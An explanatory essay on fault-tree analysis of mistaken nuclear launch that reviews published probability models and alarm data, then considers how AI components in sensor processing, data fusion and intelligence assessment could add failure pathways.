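# Fault-tree importance measures for AI components in nuclear command and early warning

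## How missile warning, the launch decision and fault trees work

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks an accident down into the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. Engineers draw fault trees for reactors, aircraft and spacecraft, and they rank the failures using importance measures, numbers that express how much each failure matters to the total risk. A few researchers have drawn fault trees for a nuclear war that starts when a state launches its weapons because it wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) consider it a distinct possibility that nuclear-armed states will bring artificial intelligence into their warning and command systems. If they do, analysts could use importance measures to examine how much the failure of one AI component would matter.

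### Mistaken launch and the other kinds

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, classify the ways a nuclear war could start by what leaders order and what they believe. In a deliberate first attack, leaders order a launch and understand the situation correctly. In an accidental or unauthorized launch, safeguards fail and a weapon launches or explodes without the leaders' order. In a mistaken launch, which the literature calls inadvertent nuclear war, leaders order a counterattack against an attack that is not happening. Locks and codes on the weapons guard against accidental and unauthorized launches but do little to prevent a mistaken one, because the order is genuine.

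Authors use these terms differently. For instance, *The probability of accidental nuclear war* (Marsh, 1985) models launches that follow false alarms, which are mistaken rather than accidental launches.

### From a sensor's signal to the president

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the American warning system after a run of false alerts. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), explained that satellites would give the first sign of an attack by detecting the infrared signature of a burning rocket motor, which the system compared with the signatures of earlier Soviet missiles. Some minutes later, ground radars would detect the missiles in flight. This pairing is called dual phenomenology. A satellite responds to heat and a radar to a solid object, so a false reading from one is no particular reason to expect a false reading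 from the other.

Four command posts monitored the data. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado judged whether an attack was under way, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska controlled the bombers. The other two were the Pentagon's command center and its alternate in Maryland. When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, officers at the four posts conferred in up to three stages.

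At a Missile Display Conference, the duty officers examined a first indication of a possible threat. Many of these conferences were routine, since a satellite sensitive enough to detect every launch also detects other sources of heat in the atmosphere and on the ground. The conference ended when the NORAD commander judged whether a threat existed. If he thought a threat was possible, more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined a Threat Assessment Conference to assess it and order first steps to help the forces survive. If the threat persisted, the president would join a Missile Attack Conference, though nobody had convened one by October 1980.

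Barrett and colleagues state this sequence as a rule in which a second sensor system must corroborate the first before a Threat Assessment Conference begins, and NORAD must have high confidence in the attack before the president is briefed. Practice was looser. Of the four Threat Assessment Conferences that Hart and Goldwater list for 1979 and 1980, two began in computers and communications equipment rather than at a sensor. In November 1979 simulated attack data entered NORAD's live computer system, and in June 1980 a chip failed.

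At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, a display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller nevertheless sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Then the Pentagon's display began to show missiles too. A declassified account at the National Security Archive mentions a display of 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already. The Pentagon's duty officer called a Missile Display Conference and later raised it to a Threat Assessment Conference, by then largely to end the affair and make sure everyone knew there was no attack.

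The cause was one faulty integrated circuit in the equipment that packaged NORAD's messages for the other posts. It was putting twos at random where the missile counts should have read zero. Officers rejected the data within minutes because the direct feeds from the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern of attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. An analyst who modeled a second sensor's confirmation as strictly necessary for the middle conference would leave this path out of the fault tree.

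### Launch on warning, launch under attack and the time to decide

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast takes less. Detection, confirmation and the conferences use up part of that time. The decision time is what remains before incoming warheads could wreck the means of ordering a coordinated reply. Barrett and colleagues put it at up to half an hour in an optimistic case, and at effectively zero for a submarine missile launched close by.

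Leaders who plan to retaliate before incoming warheads land can adopt one of two postures. Under launch on warning, evidence from one type of sensor, either satellites or radars, is enough for them to consider launching. Launch under attack requires evidence from both types, which filters out more false alarms but leaves less time to decide. Marsh modelled the sequence of events at NORAD and found that a launch after a false alarm was not very probable with launch under attack and significantly more likely with launch on warning. Leaders can instead ride out the apparent attack and rely on the weapons that would survive it.

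Barrett and colleagues assume that the United States and Russia use launch under attack in calm periods and switch to launch on warning in a crisis. If so, the check that filters out false alarms is weakest when leaders are most ready to believe one. But they also describe a debate over whether and when either state has used these postures, and they suspect that military planners deliberately encourage some of this uncertainty to complicate an adversary's plans.

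The 1980 description is also not a reliable guide to present procedure, because parts of it were out of date within months. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bomber force upon any indication of attack, but now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds first under most conditions. NORAD also stopped filling its lines with test messages in the format of a real attack warning. More than thirty years later, Barrett and colleagues still worked from accounts of the 1980s and 1990s, which they thought were roughly consistent with later descriptions of both countries' forces.

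Governments have been more open about who decides. France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a joint document on human control over nuclear use in 2022, and the American and Chinese leaders affirmed the same principle in November 2024. Saltini and Pan point out that some nuclear-armed states have made no such commitment and that nobody has a simple way to verify one. The American and Chinese affirmation also covers only the decision to use the weapons, so a human may still make that decision based on a wrong display.

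### A fault tree for a doorbell

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts from one unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works backward to its causes. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the standard text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains the idea with a doorbell. The example below is a similar doorbell with a backup battery. Each number is an invented probability that the event is present when a visitor presses the button.

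- **Top event: the doorbell does not ring** (OR gate)
  - The button fails to make contact: 0.002
  - The bell is broken: 0.001
  - The bell has no power (AND gate)
    - The mains supply is out: 0.01
    - The backup battery is flat: 0.05

The four entries with numbers are the basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. Where to stop is a practical choice, and Vesely and colleagues advise stopping at components for which failure data exist. The event above an OR gate happens if at least one of the events below it happens, while the event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do. Vesely and colleagues also insist on working down one step at a time, from each event to its immediate causes. An analyst who jumps straight from "the doorbell does not ring" to "the battery is flat" will overlook the mains supply.

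Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) stress in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that a fault tree covers only the causes of its own top event, and only those the analyst judges realistic.

An event in a fault tree also doesn't have to be a breakdown. If a drawbridge opens at the wrong moment because its attendant gave the command too early, the bridge has worked properly but still disrupts traffic. Vesely and colleagues call this a fault rather than a failure. A mistaken launch would also be a fault, since the missiles and their crews would be doing what they are meant to do.

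### Multiplying and adding

The mains supply is out on 1 press in 100. If the battery's state is independent of the mains, the battery is flat on 1 in 20 of those presses, and the bell has no power with probability 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. Multiplying the separate probabilities at an AND gate in this way requires independence. *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ericson, 2000) gives both this simple rule and the general one, which multiplies the probability of A by the probability of B *given that A has happened*. Suppose the battery recharges from the mains, so that long power cuts drain it and it is flat during half of all cuts. The probability of losing power is then 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, ten times higher, although neither component has become less reliable by itself.

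At an OR gate, the probabilities roughly add. For two independent events, the exact formula is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), where the last term is the probability that both happen, which the plain sum counts twice. This overlap is tiny when the events are rare. The doorbell's three branches add up to 0.002 + 0.001 + 0.0005 = 0.0035, and the exact value is 0.0034965. The plain sum always errs on the high side, and the error is large when the events are common. Two independent events of probability 0.5 add up to 1, but the probability that at least one happens is 0.75.

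Dual phenomenology acts as an AND gate. A false alarm passes the check only if the satellites and the radars err at the same time, and if their errors are independent, the probability of both is the product of two small probabilities, which is much smaller than either. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, identifies two kinds of event that this calculation does not cover. One arises outside the sensors, as the 1980 chip failure did, and needs its own branch under an OR gate. The other looks like an attack to both satellites and radars, as an American long-range missile with a conventional warhead might to Russia. The sensors' errors are then no longer independent, and multiplying their probabilities would badly understate the danger.

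### Frequencies and probabilities

The figure of 0.0035 applies to one press of the button. How many visitors the household misses also depends on how often visitors come. At 200 presses a year, the household misses 200 × 0.0035 = 0.7 visitors a year.

Pressing the button is the initiating event here, meaning the event that starts a sequence which may end badly. In a reactor, it might be the break of a cooling pipe. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the same method for reactors, which is to estimate how often each initiating event occurs and multiply that by the probability of the failures that must follow. The initiating event is given a frequency because it can happen many times in a year, perhaps 200, and a probability cannot exceed 1. A barrier, such as a backup battery or an officer who checks a display, is given a probability because it either works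 or fails each time it is needed. Multiplying a frequency by a probability gives another frequency, whereas multiplying two frequencies gives a quantity "per year squared", which does not measure risk.

For false alarms of attack, Barrett and colleagues assume that each type arrives at random at a constant average rate. The yearly rate of mistaken launch is then

x = Σ xᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …

where xᵢ is the yearly rate of false alarms of type i, and each p is the probability that one further condition holds, for example that officers promote the alarm to the highest conference or that leaders respond with a launch. The product is the AND gate and the sum is the OR gate. Each p has to describe the barrier as it performs during that kind of alarm, since an officer who copes well with a routine alert may cope less well with a strange one.

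A lasting condition, such as a crisis, also enters the fault tree as a probability, equal to its yearly rate times its duration in years. As a hypothetical example, if crises occur once every ten years and last a tenth of a year, the probability that one is in progress at any given moment is 0.01.

At the resulting rate of x events a year, the probability of at least one event in t years is 1 − e^(−xt). For rare events, the yearly rate and the one-year probability are almost equal, but the gap grows as events become more frequent. In the doorbell example, a rate of 0.7 missed visitors a year gives about a 50 percent chance of missing at least one that year.

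### Where the method came from

Ericson credits H. Watson of Bell Laboratories, working with A. Mearns, with devising fault trees around 1961 for the Air Force to examine the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. Boeing adopted the technique, and the Air Force contract behind its *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, of about 1963, required the probabilities of "inadvertent" and "faulty" launches. An "inadvertent" launch was an accidental launch in which equipment faults opened a silo and ignited a missile's first stage. The plan's baseline was a system that people had designed, connected and operated properly, and it did not cover a president believing a false alarm.

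Reactor engineers wanted the same kind of number and struggled to get it. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) recounts that in the 1960s a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. The commission did not believe the estimate and attributed the error to the difficulty of estimating failures that affect several components through a shared cause.

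The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full-scope attempt at probabilistic risk assessment, a method for working out what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission led the team of more than 50 people. They combined fault trees with event trees, which trace what can follow an initiating event as each safety system succeeds or fails.

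A review committee under the physicist Hal Lewis praised the study's methods in 1978, but found that the study had understated its uncertainties and that its executive summary overstated what it had shown. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and cautioned against uncritical use of absolute risk values. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small loss of coolant, a type of accident that the study had found to matter much more than people had thought.

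## Published fault trees of mistaken nuclear launch

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, searched the literature and found fewer than a dozen studies that modeled or estimated the risk of nuclear war. One of these, the 2013 study by Barrett and colleagues, combines a fault tree of mistaken launch with numbers for its events.

### From a false alarm to a launch

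The top event of their tree is a mistaken launch by the United States or Russia against the other. Its low-level, mid-level and high-level alarms are those that lead to a Missile Display Conference, a Threat Assessment Conference and a Missile Attack Conference. Barrett and colleagues assume that Russia has equivalent stages. Slightly simplified, the tree looks like this:

- **Top event: mistaken launch by the United States or Russia** (OR gate)
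  - Launch while tension is low (AND gate)
    - No crisis is in progress
    - A mid-level false alarm occurs, either an ordinary one or a nuclear terrorist attack that resembles a missile attack
    - Officers promote the alarm to the high level
    - Leaders respond with a launch
  - Launch during a crisis (AND gate)
    - A crisis is in progress
    - A mid-level false alarm occurs, as above, *or* a low-level false alarm outlasts the decision time
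    - Officers promote the alarm to the high level
    - Leaders respond with a launch

Ordinary false alarms are of the kinds that have already happened, for instance through equipment faults or odd weather.

In calm periods, a low-level alarm has no further effect unless it becomes a mid-level one. In a crisis, it can count as a mid-level alarm if officers run out of time to explain it. Barrett and colleagues draw here on the analyst Bruce Blair's account, in which NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and signs of attack from any two justified high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence would already point toward an attack, so a single sensor could supply the second sign. Officers would also count the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

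If terrorism is left out, the yearly rates of mistaken launch for one country are

calm periods: (1 − c) × m × a₁ × r₁

crises: c × (m + n × u) × a₂ × r₂

Here c is the probability that a crisis is in progress, m and n are the yearly rates of mid-level and low-level false alarms, and u is the share of low-level alarms that outlast the decision time. The probability that officers promote an alarm is a, and the probability that leaders then launch is r. Both can differ between calm periods and crises.

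### Alarms that outlast the decision time

To calculate u, Barrett and colleagues assume that the time officers need to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution. This means that an alarm which has already lasted five minutes is no closer to its explanation than a new one. If officers take y minutes on average and the decision time is w minutes, the share of alarms still unresolved when time runs out is

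u = e^(−w/y)

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler put y between 1 and 6 minutes, most likely 3.5. The decision times are in their *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”* (2013). The table applies the formula to the most likely values under launch on warning, the posture they assume for a crisis.

| Apparent attack | Decision time w | Share unresolved u |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles at the United States | 20.25 minutes | 0.3% |
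| Land-based missiles at Russia | 16 minutes | 1% |
| Submarine missiles at the United States | 3.25 minutes | 40% |
| Submarine missiles at Russia | about 0 minutes | about 100% |

The small shares are sensitive to y. If officers needed 6 minutes on average to explain an alarm, 3.4 percent of the alarms about land-based missiles at the United States would last longer than the decision time, eleven times as many. The shares also depend on the exponential distribution, which Barrett and colleagues adopted for mathematical reasons and would like to check against data. A few alarms that take half an hour to explain would hardly change the average but could multiply the share that lasts longer than 20 minutes.

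### The alarm counts and the other inputs

The alarm rates come from NORAD's own counts of its conferences, which Marsh printed in her thesis.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat Assessment Conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
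| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Barrett and colleagues leave out the routine conferences and take the third column as the rate of low-level alarms and the fourth as the rate of mid-level alarms. The low-level count rose sixfold in six years. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new rules from the Joint Chiefs of Staff on when to convene a conference, so it does not necessarily mean that the warning system was becoming less reliable.

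She also objected to treating these conferences as false alarms. NORAD defines a false alarm as a display of missiles heading for defended territory when there are none, and officers settle most displays long before anyone senior has to make a decision. She was criticizing a 1984 simulation by Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey, in which an accidental war follows whenever an alarm takes too long to resolve. Barrett and colleagues use the same counts more cautiously, since in their tree an unresolved alarm leads to a launch only if there is also a crisis, a promotion and a decision to launch.

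They give the yearly probability of a crisis a triangular distribution, which rises in a straight line from a lowest value to a most likely one and falls in a straight line to a highest. The lowest value is 0, in case such crises are no longer possible. The most likely is 0.02, which corresponds to one crisis in 50 years, the Cuban missile crisis, and the highest is 0.06, or three in 50 years. They assume a crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days. On average, these figures put the two countries in crisis for about 14 hours a year, so c is about 0.0016.

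That is enough to matter, as a calculation with the average values shows. A three-week crisis would bring each country about eight low-level alarms and only 0.05 mid-level ones. If the eight alarms seemed to show submarine missiles approaching the United States, about three would last longer than the time available for a decision. If they seemed to show land-based missiles, the expected number would be about 0.03.

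The launch probabilities rest on much less evidence. For a crisis, Barrett and colleagues knew of no applicable case, so they gave r₂ a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, with a mean of one half. For calm periods they had one case, a Norwegian research rocket in 1995 that Russian leaders examined and did not answer with a launch. They applied a standard formula for events that have never happened to this case and obtained the density f(p) = 2(1 − p), with a mean of one third. They used the same formula for the probability that a mid-level alarm is promoted.

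### Results

Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing a value for every input from its range. They give most results to one significant digit to avoid overstating their precision. In the base case, the mean probability of a mistaken launch is 0.02 a year and the median is 0.009. Ninety percent of the runs fall between 0.0002 and 0.07, a 350-fold range.

About half of the mean comes from crises, even though they take up little time. Barrett and colleagues also ran a case in which leaders never believe an alarm when tension is low. The mean then drops to 0.01 and the median to 0.003, with an interval from 0.00001 to 0.05. Terrorism contributes little in either case. In the base case, the median rate of high-level alarms is 0.01 a year from ordinary false alarms and 0.0006 a year from nuclear terrorism.

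They then tried two ways of reducing the risk. In one, a country keeps its missile submarines so far from the other's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. In the other, a country takes its forces off alert half of the time, without the other being able to tell when. These are the median yearly probabilities:

| Measure | Base case | No launch in calm periods |
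|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| One country moves its submarines | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Both countries move their submarines | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| One country lowers its alert half the time | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Both countries lower their alert half the time | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The submarine result follows from the formula for u, because moving the submarines lengthens decision times from near zero to 10 or 20 minutes. The move works only if the other country believes it has happened, and Barrett and colleagues point out that a country could exploit that belief for a surprise attack. The result for lowered alert follows almost directly from their assumption that no false alarm leads to a launch while forces are off alert. Taking both forces off alert half the time therefore has to remove about half the risk.

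### Which inputs drive the uncertainty

Barrett and colleagues also used rank correlation to find the inputs whose uncertainty contributes most to the spread of the results. This method ranks the 10,000 runs by one input and by the resulting risk, then compares the two orders. The correlation is strong if, for example, the runs with the shortest decision times tend to have the highest risk. Four groups of inputs contributed most: the decision times for low-level alarms, the yearly number of mid-level alarms, the odds that an apparent attack comes from land rather than from submarines, and the launch probabilities.

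Rank correlation differs from component importance. If historians established that leaders in a crisis would launch on exactly half of all high-level alarms, the launch probability would be the same in every run, and its rank correlation with the risk would fall to zero. But the risk would depend on the leaders' decision as much as before. If they never launched, the contribution from crises would disappear, and if they always did, it would double. Component importance measures this kind of dependence, while rank correlation is more useful for deciding what to find out next.

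A wide range doesn't guarantee a high rank correlation either. The estimates of nuclear terrorism are extremely uncertain, but this hardly affects the result, probably because terrorism is much rarer than ordinary false alarms.

### Other models of the same danger

Marsh used the same conference counts but reached a very different answer for launch under attack. Her model is a time line of detections and conferences rather than a fault tree, and it assumes that false alarms arrive independently at a combined rate of one a year from satellites and radars. An apparent attack by land-based missiles can last 30 minutes, and carrying out a launch order takes at least 3, so a mistaken launch requires a second false alarm to begin within 27 minutes of the first. The probability of this is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or 0.000051, which gives an expected wait of at least 19,467 years.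 For submarine missiles, the window is 9 minutes and the expected wait is 58,400 years. Under launch on warning, a single false alarm is enough, so the wait could be as short as one year if the president chose to retaliate.

In the model by Barrett and colleagues, by contrast, calm periods alone contribute about 0.01 mistaken launches a year, or one per country in roughly 200 years. Both models assume launch under attack in calm periods, but their estimates differ by a factor of about a hundred, mainly because they treat corroboration differently. Marsh calculated only the chance that two unrelated sensor errors coincide, which leaves out shared causes and faults outside the sensors. Barrett and colleagues estimated the chance that a mid-level alarm is promoted to the high level from the United States record, in which none ever had been. That record contains a few dozen alarms at most, too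 few to show that promotion is extremely rare, so their estimate is high partly for lack of data.

A 1986 model by Michael Wallace, Crissey and Sennott supplied much of the crisis branch, including the decision times and the exponential resolution of alarms. Barrett and colleagues describe the model as giving the probability that a serious false alarm goes unresolved *during* a crisis, and they added the probability of the crisis itself.

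In 2016, Barrett drew three further trees for the RAND Corporation, without assigning probabilities. One closely follows the 2013 tree but leaves out terrorism. In another, a conventional war near Russia's borders draws in American forces, which unintentionally cross a Russian nuclear threshold. Russia responds with a tactical nuclear weapon and then with strategic ones. Barrett counts this as inadvertent war, although Russia is escalating in response to a real attack.

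The remaining RAND tree covers Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Russian system that reportedly allows a launch without orders from the national leadership. A mistaken launch through Perimeter requires that the system works and is switched on, that there is a perceived crisis, that there are false signs of attack, and that an operator in a bunker lets the launch go ahead. The false signs are themselves an AND gate, since something resembling a nuclear explosion near Moscow must coincide with a loss of communications. Barrett suggests a terrorist bomb or a meteoroid as the source of the explosion. About eight asteroids a year explode worldwide with the energy of at least a thousand tons of TNT, but few do so near Moscow.

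Baum and colleagues widened the top event to any nuclear war between states. Their model has 14 scenarios in two branches. In six of them, a state strikes first on purpose after a war or crisis escalates. In the other eight, a state strikes because it wrongly believes another state has already attacked it. Four of these begin with a real explosion, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb, and four with a false alarm from a military exercise, a nonmilitary event, a human error or a technical glitch.

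Baum and colleagues also compiled 60 historical incidents, including the one actual nuclear war, in 1945. They declined to turn these into probabilities, because that would require judging how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree even on whether any incident since 1945 came close. The number of incidents per scenario is also not a measure of how often the scenario occurs, because they searched for some kinds of incident more thoroughly than others and expect American incidents to be overrepresented.

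Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* puts the risk that nuclear deterrence fails "on the order of 1 percent per year". Hellman reasons from partial failures, such as those recorded before a Concorde airliner crashed in 2000. Concorde tires had often burst, and more than 10 percent of these bursts had punctured a fuel tank, so the first two steps toward the crash were already on record. He treats the Cuban missile crisis similarly, as a sequence that stopped partway.

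Baum and colleagues restate the formula Martin Hellman used in 2008 for a war arising from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. It multiplies 0.06 initiating events a year by a 0.33 probability that one grows into a crisis, the probability that someone then uses a nuclear weapon, and the probability that full-scale war follows. Hellman could only place each of the last two probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5, so the result ranges from 0.0002 to 0.005 wars a year.

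Barrett and colleagues note that Hellman's 1 percent is close to their own median of 0.009. This agreement only weakly supports their estimate, because Hellman's figure covers nuclear war from all sources and should be higher if mistaken launches alone accounted for 0.009. The two estimates are also not independent, since Barrett and colleagues took their crisis probabilities from Hellman.

### Objections and replies

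The alarm counts were thirty years old when Barrett and colleagues used them and are now over forty. They may have overstated the danger even in 1985. Marsh reports that in all six Threat Assessment Conferences the sensor sites had detected no launch, and that under newer procedures NORAD's commander would probably not have convened one. The counts are also entirely American, but the model applies them to Russia.

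Barrett and colleagues acknowledge all this but reply that NORAD has chosen not to publish its alarm rates since the mid-1980s, so a lack of recent alarms on the public record does not show that there were none. The technology has also worsened in some respects. Barrett reports that Russia had only one working early-warning satellite by November 2015.

They also tested what happens if the true alarm rates are only a fraction of the old ones. The risk falls, but by less than the alarm rates do, because fewer past alarms mean fewer occasions on which officers are known to have stopped one. This raises the estimated probability that an alarm is promoted. The increase reflects how little the analysts know, rather than officers performing worse when alarms are rare.

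The launch probability is a more serious weakness. Barrett and colleagues let it range freely from 0 to 1 in a crisis, which in effect assumes that leaders would launch on half of the high-level alarms they received. If the true figure were 1 in 100, the crisis contribution to the mean would drop from about 0.01 a year to 0.0002. They concede that the shortcomings of their approach "may be most obvious" here, but respond that they set out to produce ranges, and they advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to specific values.

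That defense works for some comparisons but not for the absolute figures. The launch probability multiplies the crisis risk both before and after the submarines move, so the move reduces that risk by the same proportion whatever leaders would do. The main outside check on the absolute figures is the 37 years without a mistaken launch, which are evidence against rates above 0.08 a year. This check is weak, because even at 0.02 a year the chance of getting through 37 years without a mistaken launch is nearly even.

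Hellman points out that crises vary continuously in severity, unlike a cooling pump, which either works or fails. It is often hard to tell which of two crises was more dangerous. A fault tree with a single event called "crisis" puts a brief alert and the worst days of October 1962 in the same category, and better data would not fix this.

An OR gate adds up only the branches that the analyst has drawn, so the total is always too low if the analyst has missed a pathway. Barrett and colleagues accept that they may have underestimated the overall risk for this reason. They also treat nearly all inputs as uncorrelated, so false alarms in their model coincide with crises only by chance. In reality, a crisis might cause some false alarms, for instance by prompting military exercises. Baum and colleagues note that such exercises are often more frequent when tension is high.

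Baum and colleagues answer the objection that their model may be incomplete by saying that anyone who identifies another scenario can easily add it. This is true, and the models grew this way, from four scenarios in 2013 to 14 in 2018. But a scenario can be added only after someone has recognized it, and no one knows how much is still missing.

One such gap is AI, since no event in the 2013 tree, the RAND trees or the 2018 model is specifically the failure of an AI component. The closest precedent may be Bernard Bereanu's model from the early 1980s. Bereanu assumed that computers would take over more and more of the decisions, until a false alarm in one country's warning system could set off both countries' launch systems automatically. Marsh objected that people check the data at every step and that separate computers handle warning and launch.

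Adding an AI component to the 2013 tree would require breaking some of its basic events into smaller ones. These events are whole alarms and whole decisions, not failures of individual satellites, software or analysts, because the available data are counts of conferences. To include a machine-learning system that classifies sensor tracks, an analyst would first have to break a mid-level false alarm down into the failures that produce it, but NORAD's yearly counts do not separate the alarms by cause.

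## AI components as basic events, and their minimal cut sets

To add AI to a launch tree, an analyst has to know which tasks it performs in warning and command, and governments disclose little about that. Lin wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* in 2025 that the public did not know how any country used AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command, apart from trivial cases such as autocomplete in a word processor. More has come out since, mostly about American plans.

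### How far AI has entered warning and command

The clearest report of AI inside a nuclear command system comes from Scharre and Depp (2026), who mention in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the US Department of Defense is bringing AI into the cybersecurity of its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the equipment, procedures and people that carry warnings and orders. Otherwise, they think nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the department's adoption of AI, behind planning, intelligence analysis and office work. AI supported intelligence analysis and planning in the recent American operations in Iran, which were conventional.

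According to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), semi-automated early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results. This automation doesn't have to involve machine learning, and Agahi treats AI in early warning as something the United States could still add.

Two American projects would bring machine learning closer to this work. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks by estimating from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon was looking for AI to reduce confusion in missile defense, according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026). InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of that article, *Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме ракети й дрони* (2026), describes a system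 that would combine live video, satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports, then issue warnings with a confidence level. The system should produce results within five seconds of receiving new data, and preferably within two. Its intended users are air defense crews, but Agahi discusses the project as one that could also help nuclear warning.

The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for joint command relies on AI to organize and analyze incoming information, and one of its five lines of effort is to integrate NC3 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

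Other uses are conjecture. The New Republic's June 2026 article *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* infers from government documents, contracts and commanders' statements that AI is coming to the nuclear arsenal, including AI that predicts launches. Lin suggests AI could offer commanders possible courses of action. Agahi suggests it could compare the heat of a suspected launch with known missile signatures, or recognize a faulty sensor.

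Sources disagree about how far AI has been integrated into nuclear systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired American general, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures, but he considered indirect integration through neighboring systems all but certain. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was already supporting intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise.

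Much of this disagreement is about where the nuclear system ends. The Nuclear Threat Initiative counts the wider information environment and points to Ukraine and Iran, where militaries already use many of these applications in conventional war. That is good evidence about neighboring systems, but weaker for missile warning. Shanahan's statement also looks too strong now. It fits poorly with testimony he quotes from March 2025, in which the head of US Strategic Command said the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. And if Scharre and Depp are right about cybersecurity, some AI is now entering NC3 itself.

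The boundary matters less for a fault tree, because an analyst includes any realistic failure that helps cause the top event, whoever owns the equipment. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could. Shanahan (2026), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, sees the most consequential risks in AI that shapes what commanders believe and speeds up their decisions, rather than in AI with direct authority over weapons. An inventory of official nuclear software could miss much of this AI.

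### How each job could contribute to a mistaken launch

In sensor processing, an AI component labels a patch of heat or a radar return as a missile or as something harmless. It can mistake a natural signal, such as sunlight on clouds, for a missile, or produce a track when there is nothing in the sky. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, warn that greater reliance on AI may increase the risk of both false positives and false negatives, where the system misses a real attack. A false negative can't cause a mistaken launch, but engineers have to trade one error against the other, because a classifier tuned to miss fewer missiles will usually accept more false ones. They also have no sensor data from a real nuclear missile attack to train it on, so they would have to use test launches and simulations.

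A correct label can also contribute to the top event. A research rocket may look like a missile in speed and altitude, and the software would be right to report a launch. Agahi points out that deciding whether a launch is a threat requires an understanding of the political and military context, which an AI system may lack.

A data-fusion component combines several sensors' reports into one picture. Its most dangerous failure is to show that one sensor has confirmed another's report when it hasn't. For example, it might match a satellite's false track with an unrelated radar return, or count one report twice because it arrived by two routes. Officers who see one symbol with a high confidence level may not realize that only one sensor supports it. Careless fusion can remove the protection of dual phenomenology while making the evidence look stronger.

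Errors in intelligence assessment make an alarm easier to believe. Under the rule Blair described, strategic intelligence could supply one of the two signs of attack that NORAD needed. A language model's false warning that an enemy was preparing to strike could therefore substitute for a missing radar detection. Shanahan worries about a less visible version, in which analysts outside the nuclear system use a language model for some other purpose and its output passes into nuclear assessments without attribution. Adversaries could also use faked audio or video of political leaders to distort the signs of a coming attack.

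Agahi gives a non-nuclear example of such trust from the 2026 war against Iran, in which the American military used AI to analyze intelligence and identify possible targets. On February 28, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people. Agahi presents the strike as a result of relying on AI-generated assessments without adequately checking the underlying intelligence.

To include AI that predicts launches, an analyst would have to widen the top event to cover a first strike based on a wrong prediction. Leaders in that case would believe that an attack was coming rather than that one had begun.

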